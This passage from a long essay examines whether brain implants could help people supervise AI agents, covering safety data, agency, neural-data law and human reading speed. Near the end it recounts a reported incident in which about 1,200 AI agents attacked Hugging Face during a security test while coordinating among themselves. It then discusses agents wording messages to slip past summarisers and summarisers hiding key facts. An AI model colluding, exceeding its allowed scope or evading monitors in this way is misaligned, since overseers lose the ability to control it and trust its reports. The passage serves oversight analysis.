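This falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.09, so a true rate of 9 per cent a year would still produce a clean record one time in 20. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not detect rare events. They also compare BrainGate with brain stimulators already on the market, which have much larger records. Large studies of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for movement disorders, found infections in 3 to 5 per cent of patients, and a trial of an epilepsy stimulator found them in 12 per cent of its 230 participants.

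Other types of BCI have even shorter records, which Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) collected in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review published in October.

| Record | People | Follow-up | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating arrays (BrainGate) | 14 | 12,203 days in total | 68 related events, six of them serious |
| Blood-vessel device (Stentrode) | 4 | 12 months each | Eight mild events; no blocked veins |
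| Brain-surface device (Utrecht) | 1 | 7.5 years | Years of home use, then unreliable control |
| Stimulation through penetrating arrays | 5 | 27 years in total | 53 sensations that outlasted the stimulation, none painful |

The rows can't be ranked, because the investigators counted different things over different periods and the Stentrode result comes from only four people. Even if the Stentrode blocked the vein in half of all patients, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing no blockage in four. A large number of publications doesn't mean that many people have taken part. Xing and colleagues cite one count of 165 papers about only 67 people. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* also found that fewer than one in five of 112 studies measured clinical outcomes.

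Xing and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too fragmented to treat any implanted design as generally safe, though they don't claim that the designs are dangerous. Few serious harms have been recorded so far, but nobody knows how often they would occur in a thousand people over 20 years.

### Scarring, lost signals and replacement

Pushing electrodes into the cortex can damage small blood vessels. The brain's support cells also react to the foreign material by gathering around the electrode and gradually forming a scar. Because a spike is already faint just outside the neuron, even a thin layer of scar between the neuron and the electrode can weaken the signal. The electrodes also deteriorate. Xing and colleagues describe a study of 980 electrodes that had spent between two and a half and six years in three people's brains. Researchers found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips.

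This process is difficult to follow in a living person. A brain scan can show bleeding or swelling but not microscopic scarring. Electrical tests reflected the damage in one electrode material but not consistently in others. Signal quality doesn't prove whether the tissue is injured or healthy. A signal may weaken, or a decoder may need recalibrating, for many reasons, including a loose connection.

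In BrainGate's early years, two participants suddenly lost signals for mechanical reasons. In one case, wire bonds inside the pedestal failed, apparently because of how the manufacturer had sterilised it. In the other, caregivers accidentally knocked the pedestal against a headrest while putting the participant to bed.

Neuralink uses flexible threads, which should move with the brain better than stiff needles, and its implant has no socket through the skin. But within weeks of the January 2024 operation on Arbaugh, its first patient, some threads pulled back and left fewer electrodes usable. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), the company disclosed this in May 2024, changed how it processed the signals and reported that his performance had improved. Better software can therefore make up for some lost electrodes, at least for moving a cursor. A device that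 needed fine detail from many neurons would probably tolerate fewer losses.

If the hardware fails, the user may need another operation. Of five BrainGate participants whose arrays were removed after more than a year, three had no complications. In the fourth, a piece of tissue about five millimetres across, including some cortex, came away with the array. In the fifth, the brain's covering had stuck to the brain's surface, and the surgeon judged it unsafe to search for the rest of a fine wire. Neither person had any noticeable ill effects. But a new array might have to go into tissue that the old one had already changed, and very little evidence exists on how many times an array can be replaced.

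### Trials and approvals at the end of 2026

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial of its LINK implant. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence a regulator uses to decide whether a company may sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Neuralink also says that more than 30 people have received the implant. JawaPos' *Neuralink Kantongi Restu FDA untuk Uji Implan Otak pada Pasien ALS* (2026) notes that Bloomberg reported the approval the same day.

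The trial is for Americans severely paralysed by ALS. Participants need a reliable caregiver and should expect to take part for about 24 months, but Neuralink has not said how many it will recruit or where. If the results are good, it must still apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the riskiest devices. unwire.hk cites an American government commission's estimate that approval could take 12 to 18 months. If the first operations took place in January 2027 and Neuralink waited for 24 months of results, it could expect a decision in 2030, which would cover only people with ALS.

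Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. That claim depends on a narrow definition of BCI, since the FDA has long allowed companies to sell brain-stimulating implants for epilepsy and movement disorders. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, a June 2026 review, says that American and European regulators have approved only a few invasive BCI products, all for limited uses. It also reports that an expert consensus in China now sets standards for ethical review, informed consent and safety monitoring in clinical research on implants.

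The figure of 30 people also makes long-term use seem better understood than it is. Neuralink counted 21 people in January 2026, and UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven people had their operations in London between October and December 2025. So probably no more than 14 had lived with the implant for much over a year when Neuralink made its announcement. The company's first trial follows each person for 18 months and then for another five years, according to ALS News Today's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*, so even Arbaugh's follow-up will continue until 2030.

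The human studies on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people who are paralysed, have severe difficulty speaking or have lost much of their sight, and none concerns enhancement.

### Why results from patients don't carry over

Arbaugh's life before his operation illustrates Bostrom's point that patients have more to gain from an implant than healthy people like the engineer, who can already type, talk and hold a phone. Arbaugh had spent eight years paralysed from the neck down, tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. "I just draw in resources," he told Vance, "and give nothing out." He hoped to be useful to science, and his only real worry about the operation was that his mother would suffer if it went wrong.

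The safety evidence is also less informative about her. BrainGate's arrays sit in the part of the brain that controls movement, and the participants could already barely move. Rubin and colleagues point out that a slight further loss of movement might have gone unnoticed. A violinist might notice the same damage within a day. An enhancement device would probably also go into areas involved in attention, memory or planning, where there is no comparable safety record. In the memory trials, stimulation sometimes made patients' memory worse, and it did not improve memory in the few who already had good memories.

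Caregivers cleaned the BrainGate pedestals under a strict protocol, which may explain the low infection rate. A healthy user would do her own cleaning, and might also climb ladders and play sport. But patient trials may exaggerate some surgical risks. The people who had seizures soon after the operation had earlier brain injuries, and the man who developed a clot had already had one before. A trial of healthy people could exclude anyone with such a history.

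The biggest difference between patients and healthy people may be how long they would use an implant. Half of the BrainGate participants had theirs for 774 days or less, and six died of their underlying disease while enrolled. A healthy 35-year-old might want to use an implant for 40 years, which is far longer than any BCI has lasted.

A rough calculation shows how this changes the balance. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the risk of permanent neurological damage from electrodes beneath the brain's outer covering at under 1 per cent. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent per operation, and that such damage halves the quality of every year a person has left. Someone with ALS who expects to live for five years would lose on average

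0.01 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.025 years

which is about nine days. If being able to communicate made each of those years a fifth better, she would gain a full year.

Now suppose the engineer expects to use an implant for 40 years and needs a new one every ten. She has four operations, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 years ahead of her, and her average loss is

0.01 × 0.5 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 0.5 years

To break even, the implant would have to make each of the 40 years 1.25 per cent better than it would have been with a laptop and a headset. That is a low threshold, and advocates of enhancement could fairly say that people take similar risks for smaller rewards. But the benefit is unproven, since no device has yet improved a healthy person's reasoning. Even if such engineers broke even on average, about 40 in a thousand would suffer permanent damage while the rest became slightly better off.

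Some healthy people might volunteer for the sake of others. BrainGate already recruits participants on the understanding that they face risks to benefit future patients, not themselves. If augmented people could help keep AI under human control, the public benefit might justify asking healthy volunteers to take a risk too. That argument supports a small trial to find out whether the benefit is real, but not selling implants before anyone knows.

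*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a halt until researchers properly understand the effects on the mind. It argues that companies and consumers should not decide alone whether to merge minds with machines when there is no medical need. A complete halt would make that understanding harder to reach, because trials in patients can't fully show what an implant does to a healthy mind. A ban on sales that still allowed closely supervised research would avoid this problem.

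### What an enhancement trial would have to measure

The first requirement is a fair comparison. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, a 2026 paper on what insurers will want to know about BCIs, recommends that trials in patients compare an implant with the best existing aids, such as eye-tracking. For the engineer, the equivalent aids are a good screen, a microphone and an AI assistant she has had time to learn to use. If she performed better with an implant than unaided, but no better than with these tools, she would have no reason to have surgery.

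The trial would also have to measure how well she supervised her agents, not just her reactions or memory. Researchers could give her both good and faulty repair plans and count how many of each she rejected. They could switch the device on and off at random without telling her, provided the stimulation caused no sensation she could recognise.

Switching the device off would not reveal harm from the operation itself, because the electrodes would still be there. To detect that harm, the researchers would need detailed tests of movement, memory and mood before surgery, and a similar group of people without implants who took the same tests over the same period. They would also have to test the engineer with the device off after a year or two to see whether she had become worse at working without it.

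Such a trial could detect a benefit with far fewer people than it would need to rule out harm. If the average gain were half as large as the typical variation between people's gains, about 35 participants would usually be enough to detect it. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk of permanent damage was below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 participants without a single case, since

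0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Showing that the risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 people, around a hundred times as many as Neuralink had reported by November 2026.

Researchers would have to keep following every participant, including those who dropped out. Xing and colleagues want every trial to record whether each implant is still in use or was replaced, removed, switched off but left in place, or abandoned. They also want a separate record for each version of the software. An update can change what a device does to its user, so ten years of safe use under several versions is weaker evidence of the latest version's safety than it seems. Given what happened with the Argus II and NeuroVista, a sponsor should also set aside enough money before the first operation to pay for support and removal even if it goes bankrupt.

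### Ways round surgery

Wearable devices avoid most of these problems. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* lists the side effects of wearables as mild headaches, tiredness and sometimes reddened skin, which usually pass after 15 to 20 minutes' rest. If the manufacturer goes out of business, the user can take the cap off and buy another. But a cap on the scalp picks up a blurred signal and can deliver little detailed information to the brain.

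The Stentrode also leaves the skull closed, but it requires drugs to prevent clots. In the four-person trial, participants took two such drugs for three months and aspirin for the rest of the year. In sheep, tissue grew over the device and the vein changed shape, though the electrical readings stayed stable. No one knows whether surgeons could safely remove the device after many years.

Ultrasound would avoid putting electrodes in the brain, but the gene therapy that Merge Labs would need for writing to neurons would carry its own medical risks. Surgeons can usually remove an implant, but it may not be possible to remove an added gene from millions of neurons. For a healthy person, gene therapy could therefore be a bigger commitment than surgery. If the company later dropped the product, that person might be left with altered neurons and no device to use them.

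Wearables may be most useful as a first test. Before anyone operates on a healthy engineer, researchers could find out whether a cap that detects lapses of attention helps her catch more faulty plans than a simple reminder on her screen. A failure would not rule out a benefit from an implant, because the cap's signal might be too poor. But if the cap worked well enough, she would have much less reason to want an implant.

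## Who is deciding: agency, mental privacy and the law, from 2021

A device that helped the water-company engineer catch more faulty plans would keep her in control of her agents only if the decisions she made with it were still her own. She might find that hard to judge. The sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, usually accompanies actually causing it, but experiments on patients and BCI users show that each can occur without the other.

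### How a device could take over a decision

A co-processor might complete an intention before its user had finished forming it, as a phone keyboard does with words. If an engineer began to wonder whether to postpone a repair, a co-processor that had learned her habits could order the delay at once. She would probably think she had wanted this, though she might have decided otherwise given another minute. As the predictions improved, she would have fewer chances to find out that she disagreed.

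Stimulation could also change what she wants. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder with deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers steady pulses from electrodes deep in the brain. Some months into treatment he developed a passion for Johnny Cash and stopped listening to anything else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is a single, harmless case, but the new taste had seemed to him like his own.

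*Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that some stimulators for depression already adjust mood-related circuits in real time, and argues that there is no practical obstacle to going from this to nudging. That claim is too strong if nudging means steering someone towards a particular decision, since nobody knows how to write anything that detailed to the brain. But a cruder change, such as dulling the engineer's unease, might be enough.

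Many implants have wireless links and accept software updates, so an attacker might steal recordings or alter the stimulation, which security researchers call brainjacking. There is no well-documented attack on an implant in someone's brain. In the best-known experiment, in 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed about 30 volunteers flashing images of digits, bank cards and faces, and used a cheap EEG headset to look for the brain's response to something familiar. This reduced the researchers' uncertainty about the volunteers' private information by roughly 15 to 40 per cent. For one digit of a PIN, that would be 0.5 to 1.3 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify it, so a thief would still have to guess.

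A supplier could manipulate its users without having to break in. *AI as IA*, by the philosophers Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller, warns that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its partners. A supplier may also cause harm by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the model flatter people. Users noticed the flattery because they could read it, but if an update made the engineer more comfortable with risk, she would have no text in which to notice the change.

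Even without an update, a stimulator that keeps learning may drift from the behaviour its developers tested. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends keeping every earlier version of the model, so that doctors can restore one they trust, and confining the device to approved voltages and frequencies. These are sensible precautions against physical harm. But stimulation within the approved limits could still serve the wrong goal, and doctors will restore an old version only if somebody notices that the new one is worse.

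Dependence would make all of this harder to escape. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one possibly precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. Other changes may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that an engineer who relied on a co-processor for years might become a poor judge of whether to keep it.

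### What patients and BCI users experience

Most evidence about how stimulation affects people's sense of themselves comes from interviews. In a 2006 study, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before deep brain stimulation (DBS) and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. The patients could move much better, but 19 said they no longer felt like themselves. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and several felt the treatment had made them more like themselves.

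The studies had no comparison groups, and the illness itself can alter a person's sense of who she is. Feeling strange is also different from losing control, because someone may feel like a new person and still make her own choices, or feel normal while a device influences her decisions.

Experiments during brain surgery provide direct evidence of a gap between acting and feeling that one has acted. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during operations. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, made patients want to move. With stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move without realising it.

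BCI users can misjudge their own part in an action too. Nathan Evans and colleagues (2015) had healthy volunteers steer a cursor by imagining hand movements. Participants generally felt less agency when the cursor's movement did not match what the decoder had detected. But when the computer was correcting a badly controlled movement, they could feel more in control the more it intervened. In 2022 Andrea Serino and colleagues studied one paralysed man whose implant moved his hand by stimulating his forearm muscles. When the researchers gave him feedback that conflicted with the decoded command, he felt less responsible for the movement.

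People seem to judge their agency largely by whether the result matches what they intended. This is a problem for AI copilots, which are designed to produce good results from poor signals. A user could feel most in control when the software was producing most of the result, so asking her whether she feels in control can't replace measuring how often her refusals take effect.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whose brain stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. Without it he was bedridden. Because the stimulation affected his judgement, his doctors switched it off before asking him to choose whether to continue. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

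The engineer could make a similar rule and decide about her co-processor only when it was off. That would work at first, while she could still think well without it. After ten years of use, she might have to rely on instructions she had written before the operation, or on someone she had chosen to speak for her.

### Improving a person or replacing her

Erler and Müller define human enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond the normal range or gives them abilities that people do not normally have. An AI adviser that only gives good answers does not meet this definition, and neither does a calculator. They call the wider category that includes such advisers intellectual augmentation.

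They conclude that the two kinds of help carry different risks. An adviser that reasons for its user may weaken her own reasoning. An enhancement that alters her brain threatens cognitive liberty more, meaning freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes. An AI co-processor could carry both risks if it stimulated the engineer's brain and did some of her thinking.

They accept some delegation. A man uninterested in investing can reasonably let an adviser manage his pension, and lose a skill he never valued. But someone who always deferred to a machine on serious moral questions, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of herself. They prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which asks questions that help the user reach her own view. The engineer could use one to test a repair plan, though it would be slower than an adviser that just gave a verdict.

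The philosopher Susan Schneider worries about a more extreme loss. In *Artificial You* (2019) and articles from the same year, she argues that replacing enough of a person's mind with AI would end the person rather than improve them. One of her examples is a story by Greg Egan in which everyone has a small computer in the head that learns to imitate the brain. Once the imitation is perfect, surgeons remove the brain and the computer runs the body.

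Schneider argues that the patient's conscious life depended on her brain until the operation, and that the computer was only a copy beside it. Destroying the brain would not move that life into the computer, so the patient would die, even if her friends noticed no change. Schneider thinks replacing the brain bit by bit would have the same result more slowly.

Advocates of merging often reply that a person is a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material. Schneider answers that a pattern can be copied twice, and two separate people can't both be the original. A radical enhancement would also change the pattern that is supposed to make someone the same person.

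Schneider's argument is more convincing for sudden replacement than for gradual replacement. The body replaces much of the material in its cells over a lifetime without killing the person, and she can't say exactly how much artificial replacement would be fatal. Most current proposals add a device and leave the brain in place, so they would not kill anyone in this way. But if the artificial part grew until the brain had little effect on what the brain and device did together, the engineer could survive but lose control.

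The extended-mind thesis offers a different reply. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of a man with memory loss if he uses it as other people use their memories. *AI as IA* gives three conditions that Clark later set for an outside resource to count:

- it is reliably available, and the person typically uses it;
- she more or less automatically accepts what it provides;
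- she can get the information easily when she needs it.

If the extended mind thesis is right, a person's mind already extends beyond her brain, and adding silicon need not replace her. The reasoning of a constantly available AI adviser might even count as her own. Erler and Müller mention this possibility but note that the thesis is controversial.

Even if the claim is true, the second condition conflicts with supervision, because the engineer can't check her co-processor's advice if she accepts it automatically. A resource could also meet all three conditions while somebody else controlled its contents. If the notebook's manufacturer could rewrite it overnight, for example, the man wouldn't control his own extended mind.

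### Chile's amendment and the laws that followed

Chile was the first country to protect the brain in its constitution. A 2021 amendment to Article 19 protects "brain activity and the information derived from it", as *Superintelligence, Superintimate* translates it. The amendment is in force but leaves detailed requirements to ordinary legislation.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, brought the first major case under it. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) explains that his free licence gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv stored them in its cloud, would keep them even if he deleted his account, and could share them for purposes he had not specifically approved. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the company had violated his constitutional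 rights. Fortune (2024) reports that the court told Emotiv to delete the data.

Six US states had added neural data to their privacy laws by the end of 2026. Colorado was first, with a law that passed 61 to 1 in the House and 34 to 0 in the Senate (Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*) and took effect in August 2024. The law classes neural data as sensitive only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify people, so it might not cover a headset maker that measures attention without using the data to identify anyone.

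California followed in 2024. According to Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, its law lets people limit a business's use of their neural data to what is reasonably necessary for the product they requested. The law excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Montana's law, in force since October 2025, excludes physical effects of brain activity such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026 and covers only data from the central nervous system, so it excludes data from wristbands that record nerve signals in the arm.

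Vermont's law goes further on consent, but does not take effect until January 2028. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that companies will need clear consent and must limit processing to what is reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection. It is unclear whether a company could avoid this limit by listing advertising as a purpose from the start. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Delaware's governor signed that state's law on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Delaware News reports that it requires opt-in consent and covers some inferences that companies draw from other data.

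From January 2027, a separate California law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law sets a maximum penalty of $500 per violation, and it exempts tools that ensure safety. A water company might argue that a cap monitoring its engineer's attention is exempt.

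Congress has not passed a comparable law. The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), known as the MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the subject and recommend rules within a year. It would later restrict federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology. The bill was introduced on 29 September 2025, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2925* (2025). In November 2026, Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, described federal protection as a patchwork of existing powers, such as the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive business practices.

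UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand on 11 November 2025. Debnath (2026), in *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*, calls it the first such recommendation at the global level. According to ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026), it covers neural data and other data that could be used to infer mental states. It is not a treaty, and countries have to put it into effect through their own laws.

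### Does neural data need its own rules?

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argues that people need a right to cognitive liberty, with rules that account for how neural data differs from other data. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, she thinks that if others could observe people's thoughts, people would censor their thinking as well as their speech. She would also distinguish what someone deliberately expresses from what passes through their mind.

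Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that neural data currently reveals little that other data does not. A phone's search history may show that its owner is ill, pregnant or looking for another job, while a consumer headset may not reliably show whether its wearer is paying attention. She and Iris Coates McCall have also questioned whether such headsets measure what their makers claim. If they don't, a special law for neural data could make them seem more credible than they are, while companies kept collecting more revealing information.

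Wexler's argument seems convincing for headsets. Even in the PIN experiment, which used images chosen to provoke a response, the attackers got only partial information about a digit. Her argument is weaker for implants. A motor cortex decoder has already picked up numbers that people were counting silently, which a search history would not contain. A company could also store recordings now and learn more from them later with better models.

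As a compromise, *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests limiting commercial devices to the brain's motor areas unless patients consent to broader recording. The rule is clear, but it would not have kept the silent counting private.

Public opinion may favour separate rules for neural data. In 2026 the British data regulator commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 people. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* (2026) reports a strong consensus among the jurors that neural data is fundamentally different, because it captures thoughts and intentions people can't fully control. They wanted a new legal category for it. A jury this small can't represent a country, and its views are better evidence of what people would find intrusive than of what the devices can detect.

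José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi and wrote the article in The Transmitter, would base the rules on how people use data instead of where it comes from. This would avoid treating the same inference differently depending on its source, as the present definitions can. Several state laws would treat the recording as sensitive if the water company inferred the engineer's doubts from EEG, but California's and Montana's rules on neural data would not apply if it inferred them from her pupils. California's new employment law partly solves this by restricting AI that infers emotions from any source.

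A rule about use is harder to enforce, though, because an inspector can find an electrode more easily than an inference inside a company's software. Lawmakers could also combine the two approaches by prohibiting harmful inferences from any data and adding stricter rules for implants, which record more and which the user can't easily take off.

### Do the laws cover writing to the brain?

Most of these laws regulate information that comes out of the brain. If a co-processor gradually reduced the engineer's unease about bad plans, the harm would come from the stimulation, which the state privacy laws do not regulate. They would cover the recordings that guided it. But if she had consented to a device that "supports calm decisions", using those recordings to time the pulses would probably count as necessary for that purpose.

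Vermont came closest to a direct rule. An unsuccessful bill there would have banned "consciousness bypass", which BillTrack50 describes as using neurotechnology to manipulate brain activity without a person's conscious awareness. A later bill originally included a similar ban, but legislators removed it. The final version, *An act relating to neurological rights* (Vermont Legislature, 2026), recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity and asks an advisory council for proposals by 15 January 2027, but contains no penalties.

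The ban would have been hard to write well because people are not conscious of most of what stimulation does, even when it stops an unwanted tremor. A better rule might depend on whose goal the stimulation serves and whether the user agreed to that goal while the device was off.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to this. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's introductory text mentions machine-brain interfaces as one possible means of doing this. But it would be very hard to prove that a slight change in the engineer's mood distorted her decisions and caused a burst pipe.

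| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach stimulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's Article 19 | In force | In principle, because it protects brain activity itself; the Emotiv case concerned recordings |
| Six US state privacy laws | Four in force; Delaware's starts in 2027, Vermont's in 2028 | Only through the recordings that guide it |
| California's employment law | Starts in January 2027 | No |
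| Vermont's neurological rights act | In force since May 2026 | It recognises a right but has no penalties |
| MIND Act | Not law | The FTC would study it |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted; not binding | Yes, as guidance to governments |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force | Yes, if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm |

Medical regulators do control stimulation. In the United States, the FDA's authority covers devices meant to affect the body's function, so a company could not avoid review just by calling an implant an enhancement. The FDA would examine whether the device was safe and did what its maker claimed. A device that reliably made people calmer could pass both tests and still make the engineer too ready to approve what her agents proposed.

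The MIND Act would at least raise this problem. It defines neurotechnology to include devices that stimulate or alter the nervous system, and would have the FTC identify which uses the law should forbid even with consent, including devices designed to manipulate behaviour. Useful rules for a co-processor might require a log of every stimulation, readable by an independent examiner, and forbid anyone to pay for influence over the device. They could also let the engineer refuse an update without losing support for the version she already had.

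## Whether augmented people could keep up with AI

Even if the law ensured that a co-processor served only the water-company engineer's own goals, she would still be supervising agents that read, write and act much faster than she does. Musk thinks a faster connection would help, because people think faster than they can type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, doubt that people think faster than they can type. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second.

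### Where the ten bits come from

Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so her rate is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

How hard she strikes each key doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

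A typist's fingers might slow her down, but speaking is hardly faster. At 160 words a minute, the same method gives 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first and turn it afterwards. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

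The senses are far faster. A single cone, one of the cells in the eye that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about six million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained this ratio. The reason seems to be partly that the senses handle many things at once, whereas people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

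Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds and 13 for the words. But the kind of merge Musk wants would need rates many times higher than any of these. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he could just use a telephone. According to Neuralink's figures, several of its users already move a cursor at about that rate.

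### Replies to the estimate

Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, drew the same distinction in a published comment, arguing that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

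Matt Angle, of the implant company Paradromics, illustrates the difference with a calculation. Suppose each of 14 major joint groups can take ten positions, and someone records them ten times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

However, people don't deliberately choose most of those positions. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for behaviour and concludes that the mind limits the body, rather than the other way round.

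Angle still thinks implants need to record a lot of data. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the number takes only a few dozen bits. His company sells high-capacity implants, so he has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. More electrodes could make a device better at detecting what the engineer has decided, even if they didn't help her decide faster.

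In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Boxuan Jiang (2026) is more open to Musk's view. All the measurements come from people using their own bodies, so the brain might produce a faster stream of plans that doesn't show up in behaviour. Jiang expects implants to bring gains at first, mainly by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors. After that, he thinks the limit will increasingly be how fast a person can form an intention and confirm that it is her own. If an implant user made deliberate choices several times faster than any healthy person, and just as well, that would be good evidence of a faster inner stream.

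Even if such a stream exists, the engineer is probably limited more by the time needed to understand the options than by the time needed to send a decision. Communicating a choice among 1,024 repair plans takes ten bits, or about a second at Zheng and Meister's rate, while understanding the plans well enough to choose could take weeks.

### Reading what 1,200 agents wrote

OpenAI's agents produced a large amount of such material in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face during a security test. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Suppose each contained 50 words, which is only a guess and may be far too low for the files. Someone who read 240 words a minute, close to the average that Xie and Alanwar give for non-fiction, would need

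70,000 × 50 / 240 ≈ 14,600 minutes

or about 243 hours. That is six weeks of full-time work. The attack lasted three days, and a team would have needed about ten people, each reading eight hours a day, to get through everything in that time.

A faster connection would hardly help. The text would be about 21 megabytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second broadband line could deliver to a screen in under two seconds. An implant that delivered it instantly would save only that time, and the person would still need 243 hours to read it.

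An implant might also spare the reader some eye movements. If these took up a quarter of her reading time, she would still need 182 hours without them. Xie and Alanwar report that people can read at up to about 45 bits per second before comprehension suffers. If each word carries five bits, as it did for the typist, she would need 108 hours at that speed. To save much more time, an implant would have to improve comprehension, and nobody has shown how to do that.

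A diagram of which agents were writing to which would make better use of the speed of the eyes. It might show within seconds that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were in contact. This requires no surgery, but somebody has to think to ask for the diagram, and the software that draws it has to be reliable.

AI summaries could save even more time. If a model reduced the 3.5 million words to 5,000, a person could read the summary in 21 minutes but would have difficulty knowing what it left out.

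She could check the summary by reading a random sample of the original messages. Suppose it leaves out or distorts something important in 700 of them, or 1 per cent. If she reads 300 messages, which takes about an hour, she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 700. If the summary instead leaves out only the seven messages in which the agents plan their attack, a sample of 300 would include one of the seven only about 3 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, she would have to read about 24,000 messages, which would take 85 hours. A small sample can therefore catch a careless summariser but would probably miss a few crucial facts that a summariser had hidden.

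A second AI could summarise the same messages. If each model missed one crucial message in ten, and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But related models may miss the same things, and agents with information about the summarisers could word their messages to get past both. Summaries can make up for slow reading only if the engineer has good reason to trust the summariser, and an implant that delivered summaries faster would not give her that reason.

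### Comparing rates of progress

Interfaces and AI are both improving, but the usual measures of their progress differ enormously. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running record of such experiments, still gives that figure. Growth may have sped up since then. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Ian Stevenson re-analysed the data and got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions.

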